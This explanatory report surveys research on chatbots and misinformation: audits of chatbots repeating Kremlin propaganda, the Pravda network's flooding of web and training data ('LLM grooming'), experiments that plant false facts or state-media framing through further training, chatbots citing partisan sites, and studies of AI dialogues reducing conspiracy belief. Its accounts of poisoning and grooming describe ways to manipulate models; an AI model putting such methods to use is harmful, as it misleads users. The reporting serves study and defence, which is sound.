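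The questions in these audits were deliberately difficult. NewsGuard uses three styles of prompt, called innocent, leading and malign. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a March 2025 test in which NewsGuard put 15 stories to ten chatbots in all three styles. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33% of the 450 answers. Malign prompts, which imitate someone trying to exploit the chatbot, made up a third of the test. In principle, every failure could have come from those prompts, which a person sincerely checking a claim would not use. The failures were surely more mixed, but the overall rate doesn't show how often the chatbots would have repeated a falsehood to such a person.

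Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard's March test because NewsGuard had not published all its prompts or its coding rules. They also wrote that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and had failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. On 22 April 2025, they ran their own test of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using 13 questions, five of them NewsGuard's. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim.

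NewsGuard has a reasonable reply to part of this. It tests claims in the month they are spreading, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that repeating a test weeks later may give different results because chatbots have begun to cite new debunks. Full Fact saw several answers change in this way. The April test came after NewsGuard's report had drawn wide attention to the stories, so some of the drop from 33% to 5% may reflect better evidence online. Alyukov and colleagues also wrote eight of the 13 questions themselves.

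A larger study supports the lower figures. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, used software to sample documented Kremlin propaganda and news items, write the questions and assess the answers of five prominent models. Propaganda appeared much less often than the small tests suggested and was particularly rare in answers to questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

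### How a false story reaches an answer

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false story from the results. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network's main purpose was to influence chatbots, a tactic often called LLM grooming.

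Alyukov and colleagues thought data voids were a better explanation. A data void is a topic that few reliable pages cover, so a search returns mostly unreliable ones. In their test, 34 answers cited a Pravda site. Fourteen were answers to NewsGuard's questions, and the other 20 were answers to questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no such citations. If grooming had affected the models in general, citations should have appeared across all three groups.

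The two explanations overlap, because one way to exploit a data void is to fill it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that propagandists may sometimes create voids themselves. An invented event begins as a void, since no honest reporter has reason to write about it until somebody debunks it. A NewsGuard editor described much the same mechanism in Lawfare, writing that chatbots answered correctly about heavily reported events such as the killings in Bucha, but that false stories appeared in their answers after fringe sites had repeated them widely. The two sides mainly disagree about how common the problem is and how much of it to blame on deliberate manipulation.

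Alyukov and colleagues concluded that users are unlikely to encounter such content under normal conditions, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. But people who use a chatbot for fact-checking often ask very specific questions because they have just seen a specific rumour, and that rumour may be about a poorly covered topic.

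*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a report in which the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The European Union and the United States have both sanctioned this supposed human rights group, which was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. The researchers asked the models about the claims in English, German and French. In 52% of the answers, the model rejected or debunked the claim in some way. In 16.6%, it endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the topic without telling the user what kind of organisation the source was.

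GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited the foundation as evidence that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian warehouses and shops. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model, which had been available only through the API. At least two of the others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2, were also small or older models. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how the best chatbots of late 2026 perform, but they show that a model can fail even on an absurd claim if the only pages that discuss it in detail support it.

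Publishers' access rules can worsen the shortage of good sources. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the American think tank FDD, notes that leading newspapers usually have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. Suzgun and colleagues point out that AI companies that respect the BBC's restrictions may find its journalism harder to retrieve than less protected sources. Chatbots can also pick up false stories from reputable sites. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes on X, both of which chatbots use.

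NPR describes a working paper in which Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* covers 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications by eight influence operations. The models rejected a fabrication 93% of the time if a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and 76% of the time if none had. They repeated the fabrication in 3% of all answers, and in another 16% they left the user unable to tell whether it was true.

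The fact-checks may not explain the whole 17-point difference, because other outlets may have corrected the same stories. But the models often echoed the specific wording of corrections published before their training ended, which suggests that they had learned from the fact-checks themselves.

Chatbots can learn falsehoods in the same way. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the misled models gave the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time. Training them on the truth afterwards restored the correct fact but did not fully correct later decisions that depended on it. A second experiment used Facebook posts that exaggerated how many people police had arrested for arson during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped giving the exaggerated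 number but still claimed that people had been arrested for arson, which a test of the number alone would have missed. However, the experiment used concentrated false text, whereas commercial models are trained on the same claim among a vast amount of other writing.

### The same question in two languages

Governments can also affect training data without targeting chatbots, by controlling what their own press publishes. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traced this process from the training data to the answers, mostly in China.

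The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for five-word sequences that also appear in news the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Companies might have filtered out such material, so the researchers also gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web text, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

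To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, further training on state-coordinated news. In answer to a question in Chinese, the model called China an autocratic country before this training and a democracy afterwards. With as few as 6,400 added documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers warn that recently added documents influence models more, so the experiment probably overstates the text's effect in ordinary training.

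Researchers put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine people, who did not know which language each answer had come from, rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Those answers came from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but the researchers have since repeated the work with current models. These included GPT-5.5, which they tested for 38 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more often GPT-5.5 favoured those in power when asked in the local language.

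A favourable answer is not necessarily false, and the comparison between countries shows a correlation. The researchers have no evidence that governments meant to influence chatbots in the past. Two people who ask about the same government in different languages may get different impressions of it, even from an American company's model. NPR and NewsGuard asked all their questions in English, so their result may not hold in other languages.

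Web search may reduce the problem, because a chatbot can read pages in languages that the user can't. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in a Turkish-language article, which a chatbot found and explained to him.

### Partisan sites posing as local news

In the United States, reliable pages are often scarcest on local politics. By June 2024, NewsGuard had counted at least 1,265 websites that posed as local news outlets for political purposes or had undisclosed political funding, according to Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024). The country had 1,213 daily local newspapers in 2023. Many of the websites, which critics call "pink slime", target swing states.

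Two NewsGuard analysts tested how chatbots handle partisan sites and published the results in Politico Magazine in September 2026. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) gives the main figures. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote questions about midterm candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. They put the questions to seven chatbots and collected 168 answers.

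The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 81 of their 168 answers (48.2%). ChatGPT did so most often (70.8%) and Grok least (29.2%). The other five ranged from 37.5% to 54.2%, a difference of only four answers, since each chatbot gave 24. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts thought this might be because the left-leaning sites post far more often.

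The analysts picked subjects that the sites had covered, so there was always a partisan page for the chatbot to find, and the 48.2% is not the rate for election questions in general. The figure also counts citations rather than errors, and a chatbot can take a correct date or a genuine quotation from a partisan site. Most answers that cited one of these sites cited other sources as well. Only 7.7% of the answers cited only pink slime in the text itself, and those answers also listed other sources at the end.

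Studies of foreign propaganda suggest that a citation to an unreliable site is a reason to look more closely at a chatbot's answer, but weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Alyukov and colleagues found a Pravda link in 34 answers, only four of which used it to support the false claim. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or there may have been little else to find on those stories.

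With partisan sites, the more likely harm is a one-sided selection of true facts. Readers can allow for that only if they know who is behind the source, and the chatbots mentioned a site's partisan nature in just one of the 168 answers.

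## Conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in the journal Science in September 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation of about eight minutes with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by roughly 20% on average. Conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people, seem especially hard to correct, even with accurate answers, because a believer can dismiss any contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. The study also challenged the argument of some psychologists that facts alone cannot shift these beliefs because they satisfy needs, such as a desire for certainty or control.

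### The 2024 experiments

The researchers ran two main experiments with American adults recruited and paid through an online survey platform. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The results include only people who named an actual conspiracy theory and did not start out doubting it.

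Participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. In the treatment group, the model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, along with instructions to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. It had no web access. In the control group, the model discussed an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Afterwards, everyone rated the same sentence again. The control group was needed because people who start with high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time, whatever happens in between.

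In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among participants who talked to the AI about their theory than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. The treated participants' ratings fell by 21% and 19% of their starting levels, which is where the "roughly 20%" comes from. That figure is the average drop in belief, not the share of believers who gave up the theory. Someone who starts at 80 and drops by 20% ends at 64, still thinking the theory is more likely true than false. In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants ended up doubting their theory (a rating below 50), compared with 2.4% of the control group.

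The effect is still large compared with earlier methods. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* combined 273 results from 56 samples. Costello and colleagues give the average effect in that research as 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the ratings are), against 1.15 and 0.79 in their own experiments. Part of the difference comes from how they chose participants. Everyone started in the upper half of the scale, so the standard deviation of the starting ratings was only about 15 points. In a later experiment, the standard deviation after the conversation was about 25 points. Dividing the changes in belief by 25 points instead would give effects of about 0.7 and 0.5, still several times the earlier average. Many of the older methods also had a different aim, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

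The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief in the theory had barely changed since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the conversation would still have lowered average belief by 12.7 points.

Belief in other theories also fell, though by much less. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories they had not discussed fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Most people did not believe most of these theories to begin with, so their ratings had little room to fall. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation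 and 3.3 after the unrelated one.

All of these results are people's ratings of their own beliefs. In the second experiment, treated participants also said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory and to argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory, which was low from the start, did not clearly change. The experiments did not observe whether people later acted on these intentions.

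A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims that the AI made in a sample of conversations covering 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. That is impressive for a model working from memory, since models without search did badly on PolitiFact's claims. The AI probably did well because people have been debunking the most popular conspiracy theories for years, so its training data contain plenty of good material. The sample was also small compared with the number of conversations.

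A chatbot told to debunk conspiracy theories might also talk people out of believing something true. About 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but with only about 25 of them, the estimate was compatible with anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

### The correction of the Science paper

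In June 2026, Science published an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had learned that others were having trouble reproducing some of the published figures. The researchers found two causes: the analysis had not applied the rules for excluding participants the way the paper described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

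The researchers sent Science a corrected analysis and said its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that no findings or conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

The paper's public data archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), has contained the corrected data since 29 September 2026. After the new screening, 748 people remain in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 gave ratings both before and after the conversation. The original paper reported 2,190 participants. The corrected summary still reports that belief fell by about 20%, and that this fall lasted two months, occurred across many theories and extended to people with deeply entrenched beliefs. It also reports the same smaller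 effects on unrelated theories and on intentions.

The detailed figures above, such as the 16.8 and 12.3 points, predate the correction and may have changed slightly. The sample shrank by about 7%, which is unlikely to have created or hidden an effect of that size. But the researchers who made the errors also did the reanalysis, so experiments with new participants are better evidence that the effect is real. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, though he gave no figures. Most of the other follow-ups share at least one researcher with the original study, but they all collected new data, so the faulty dataset cannot explain their results.

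### Which parts of the conversation matter

The original conversations had many features that could have changed people's minds. The AI offered facts, but it was also polite, wrote at length and may have seemed neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which of these mattered by running the experiment with GPT-4 and 1,290 believers, using the original version and seven others that each changed one feature.

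| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Asked for the first rating before participants gave their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
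| Left the participant's evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the original. An earlier version of the paper *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect without evidence, but the newest reports a small one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so some of the other changes may have small effects that it missed.

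These results help answer the objection that participants lowered their ratings to please the researchers, which psychologists call a demand effect. Participants whose AI gave no evidence could guess the desired answer just as easily, because it still told them their theory was false, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points. If people had mainly been trying to please the researchers, announcing the AI's purpose in advance should also have produced a larger fall, and it did not.

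The findings may not fully apply to ordinary fact-checking, where the chatbot has usually not been instructed to change the person's mind. Belief fell about as much when the AI was told to inform people as when it was told to persuade them. But even when informing, the AI was instructed to provide relevant facts and counterarguments, and participants had already explained why they held their belief. Someone who only asks a chatbot whether a claim is true gives it much less information to respond to.

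A second experiment, with 903 believers and GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message that addressed the participant's own theory and reasons, and 1.4 after a conversation about something else. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message achieved 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth may therefore add something, but most of the effect occurs without it. This makes the finding more relevant to chatbots on social media, which often reply only once.

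Without evidence, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its first messages, it acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The weak result may therefore be due to both the lack of evidence and the moral appeals that replaced it, which some people may have found irritating.

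In another analysis, belief fell further when the AI's first message contained more factual rebuttal or cited more sources. Efforts to build rapport made almost no difference. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because a theory with plenty of evidence against it may both attract more factual replies and be easier to give up.

Participants' own explanations also suggest that facts persuaded them. The researchers analysed explanations from 1,058 people in the seven versions with evidence. Those who had lowered their ratings mostly credited the AI's evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. But 474 people (45%) had not lowered their rating at all, and they often complained that the AI's replies lacked depth or evidence, or that it seemed biased.

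People respond to what looks like evidence, whether or not it is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI could also raise belief in conspiracy theories by arguing for them.

### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

People might accept facts from a machine that they would reject from a person, because a machine seems impartial and admitting an error to it is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by telling some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". All of them actually had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o.

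The label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on average. Among participants who named a different kind of belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one, it fell by about 5 points. The researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In closing comments, 45% of the expert group clearly described the expert as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

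*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) describes a similar test with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and concludes that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being seen as AI. The two studies differ on whether the AI label makes chatbots less persuasive, but neither supports the idea that people change their minds because they defer to a machine.

Trust in AI still plays some part. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people, who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. The conversation's effect on belief was about two points larger for each step up the scale. Even among people whose trust was well below average, belief fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group.

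Apparent political bias may hurt a chatbot's persuasiveness more than being an AI does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. The debunking experiments used a chatbot with no party label, but Grok, for example, might do worse with Democrats, since Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to its fact-checks on X.

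### Conspiracy theories about recent events

A chatbot has plenty of evidence to use against old conspiracy theories, but much less after a sudden event. A gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and within a week half of Americans had heard the claim that the attack was staged. Little was known about the gunman or his motives. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) began an experiment three days after the shooting. They ran another in September 2025, six to eight days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

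The first experiment had 789 participants, of whom 472 believed or leaned towards a conspiracy theory about the attack. The second had 1,042 such participants. The researchers assigned half of the participants to a conversation with Google's Gemini, which tried to change their minds over at least five rounds. A quarter discussed cats and dogs with Gemini, and the remaining quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event with links to news organisations.

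In the Trump experiment, the debunking conversation reduced participants' belief in their own theory by 7.0 points more than the pet conversation did, and by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet did. In the Kirk experiment, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. The fact sheet therefore reduced belief by only about one point more than the pet conversation did. It contained accurate information but, unlike the debunking conversation, didn't respond to what each reader believed.

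These effects are about half as large as those for older theories. One reason may be the shortage of evidence. Another is that these participants were less convinced to begin with. Their belief averaged around 64 across the study's measures, compared with about 81 in the *Just the Facts* experiments, partly because the researchers included people who were unsure.

Because little information was available in the Trump case, Gemini used less factual argument than the AI did with older theories and put more emphasis on how little anyone yet knew. Many of its replies told people to rely on credible sources or asked what evidence would change their minds. In the Kirk case, where more facts were available, its approach was closer to the usual one. Success without many facts does not really contradict the finding that evidence matters, because pointing out that a claim has no support is also a form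 of reasoning, and the AI that was barred from using evidence was barred from using reasoning too.

In 34 of the debunking conversations in the Kirk experiment (about 3%), Gemini wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Leaving these conversations out does not change the immediate results much. But in normal use, a chatbot that denies a widely reported killing could easily make someone more suspicious of a cover-up.

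More people left the debunking conversations than the other conditions, which could distort the results if those who left were the most committed believers. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking group, three out of the pet conversation and none out of the fact-sheet group. Costello and colleagues counted the beliefs of everyone who left as unchanged. When they made a much more pessimistic assumption about who had left, debunking's advantage over the fact sheet was no longer certain in the Trump experiment, but it held up in the larger Kirk experiment.

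### Effects on the next conspiracy theory

Two months after the first attack on Trump, police charged a second man with trying to assassinate him. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this new event. Those who had had the debunking conversation were less likely than the others to say that the truth would be hidden from most people, with about half the odds (odds ratio 0.48).

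An earlier version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* described treated participants as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the second event, but halving the odds is not the same as halving the probability. If 60% of the comparison group held the belief, the odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. Halving the odds to 0.75 would lower the share of believers to 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%, a substantial drop but well short of half.

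The results of the Kirk experiment were less encouraging. A mass shooting took place at a church in Michigan two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, and 872 of the original believers later answered questions about it. The debunking conversation had made almost no difference to their belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting (0.5 points). Their belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower than in the comparison group, but after the researchers adjusted for who had returned, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. This follow-up deserves more weight than the one after the Trump experiment because it was larger and the researchers registered their plan for it in advance. Any protection the conversations give against later conspiracy theories is probably small.

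### Antisemitic theories and the 2020 election

Conspiracy theories that are closely tied to prejudice or party loyalty might be harder to correct. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the report. The experiment ran in January 2025 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the chatbot.

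Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking conversation than after a conversation about working from home. A third group read only a statement that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. This also tested for demand effects, because it made the disapproved answer obvious without giving arguments. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the statement did, so disapproval alone accounts for about four points at most. A long conversation might create more pressure to agree than a short statement, but the experiments in which the conversations included no evidence suggest that pressure is not the main cause.

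A month later, 896 of the participants rated their theory again. In the debunking group, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so about 80% of the drop remained. However, belief in the control group had also declined over the month, so the conversation did not account for all of the remaining drop. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the initial change persisted, which is less durable than in the Science study.

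The conversations did not improve attitudes towards Jews overall. Among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. The conversations reduced belief in the theories less among the most conspiratorial and antisemitic participants.

The report also shows why a standard fact sheet may not address a particular believer's arguments. The researchers recorded the claims that 112 participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that Jews or other elites are deliberately replacing white populations. Only one participant made each of 60% of the claims. A human debunker could prepare answers to the common claims but would struggle to prepare for all of them, whereas a chatbot can respond to each one as it comes up.

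The smallest effects come from experiments on the belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports two of these experiments, run before the 2024 election with 1,170 and 598 participants. About 87% had voted for Trump in 2020. In the second experiment, belief that fraud had changed the result fell by 2.8 points more after an evidence-based conversation than after one about pets. Participants' confidence in their own statements about the election fell by 3.1 to 4.4 points more, depending on which participants the analysis included.

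It was also less clear that evidence caused the change. In one analysis, belief that fraud had changed the result fell by 3.3 points when an AI said the fraud theory was false without offering facts or reasons, about as much as when the AI gave evidence. But only the evidence-based conversation reduced participants' confidence in their own statements.

The next table compares the main experiments. Each figure is the drop in participants' ratings of their own statements, minus any drop after an unrelated conversation.

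| Subject | Model | Additional fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any theory, 2024 (before the correction) | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 and 12.3 |
| Any theory, *Just the Facts* | GPT-5.2 | 13.1 |
| Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 |
| First attack on Trump | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 |
| Fraud in the 2020 election | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.1 to 4.4 |

The models and participants also differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the topic. But GPT-4 Turbo produced both the largest and the smallest figures, which suggests that the model is not the main reason for the gap. In the Science study, belief among people who chose to talk about fraud in the 2020 election fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group, about three times the effect in the dedicated election experiments. Those experiments recruited mostly older Trump voters while Trump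 was running again, and for many of them conceding the point may have meant conceding something about their own side. People who use chatbots to check political claims may often be in the same position, so the election experiments are probably a better guide to such claims than the headline figure of 20%.

### Would believers choose to have the conversation?

In all of these experiments, people were taking part in a survey, usually for payment, and had not sought out a chatbot that would argue with them. Costello and colleagues note that participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, and that few left when they found out. This makes it less likely that the sample included only people who were eager to reconsider. But participants who left early would usually have lost their payment, and someone using a chatbot at home doesn't have that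 reason to stay.

Boissin and colleagues used a less committed group of survey takers. Of those told they would talk to an AI, 43% dropped out, as did 47.5% of those told they would talk to an expert. If everyone who left kept their original belief, the average fall in conspiracy belief would be between 5 and 6 points instead of 10. That lower figure may be closer to the effect of offering such conversations to every visitor to a website.

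Rabb and colleagues call getting believers to engage a central challenge. The team has set up a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone can discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI. They suggest bringing believers to it through advertising or recommendations from people they trust. In the Science paper, Costello and colleagues thought it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. They proposed AI accounts that reply to people who post conspiracy theories on social media, where other readers would also see the correction.

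Such replies would not require believers to seek out a debate, and the experiment with single messages suggests that one well-targeted reply can have much of the effect of a conversation. But participants in that experiment had just explained their reasons to the AI and were paid to read its answer. On X, few people see a typical reply from Grok, and the person who wrote the original post may not be one of them.

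## What happens when the chatbot is wrong, and what users learn

The AI in the debunking experiments was nearly always right, so people who believed it usually ended up better informed. Everyday chatbots make more mistakes, and people who ask them to check a claim usually don't know enough to spot those mistakes.

### Discernment

A fact-checking tool can appear to work just by making people suspicious of everything. Researchers therefore measure discernment, the gap between a person's belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Someone who believes 12 of 20 true headlines and 6 of 20 false ones has a discernment of 60% − 30% = 30 points. If a general warning leads this person to reject two more headlines of each kind, the figures become 50% and 20%, and discernment is still 30 points.

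People can be more sceptical of news without being more discerning. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined many studies of how people judge news. People were more sceptical in studies that showed a picture with each headline, but no better at telling true from false.

### When ChatGPT called true headlines false

Some of the researchers who worked on PolitiFact claims had earlier tested how a chatbot's verdicts affect readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, could click to reveal that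 check, or saw one written by a person.

ChatGPT answered from memory in March 2023. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines: it called three true and four false, and gave uncertain answers on 13.

Seeing these checks did not improve discernment. It fell by 4.5 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, while belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often wrote that an event was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened, and some readers may have taken that as mild support. But there were only two such headlines, so the rise may have had more to do with those particular stories.

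Human-written checks, which were all correct and began with a clear verdict, raised discernment by 18.06 points. Greater belief in true headlines accounted for 15.63 of those points. The researchers collected this group's answers a year after the others, because reviewers had asked for the comparison, so participants were not strictly randomised between this group and the rest. That probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 18 points.

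Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks, and on average they opened them for slightly more than half of the headlines. When ChatGPT had correctly called a false headline false, belief in it was 29 points higher among those who opened the check than among those who didn't. Those who opened the checks were also more willing to share every kind of headline.

DeVerna and colleagues warn that this comparison does not show cause and effect, since participants chose which checks to open. Their other results suggest that the checks caused little of the gap. If opening a check had raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, belief across the whole group would have risen by about 15 points, and discernment would have fallen by nearly as much. Discernment fell by only 0.27 points. More likely, people opened checks on stories they already found believable, and many kept their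 opinion after reading that the story was false.

### Slanted chatbots that could search

He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had more encouraging results with newer technology in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One could use only left-leaning news sites and wrote from a left-leaning perspective, while the other could use only right-leaning news sites and wrote from a right-leaning perspective. Both also consulted fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

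Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again. In the first experiment, 412 Americans used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the second, 293 chose one chatbot and used it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
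|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People were less willing to follow a chatbot that called a false headline true. Recent models more often cast doubt on true but surprising reports than endorse fabrications, so their more common mistake is also the one users follow more readily.

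The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain than the others because the chatbots made few mistakes. They correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the chatbot and the experiment. The headlines the chatbots got wrong may also have been unusually confusing to people. Nobody rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot, so some participants may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it.

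A right verdict raises trust in a true headline about as much as a wrong one lowers it, so the average effect depends mostly on how often the chatbot is right. If it gives the right verdict on a share *a* of true headlines and calls the rest false, the figures from the first experiment imply an average change in trust of 0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*). At 90% accuracy, trust rises by 0.74 points on average, although the chatbot still misleads users who get a wrong verdict. At 70%, the average rise is 0.36 points, and at about 51% the gains and losses cancel out.

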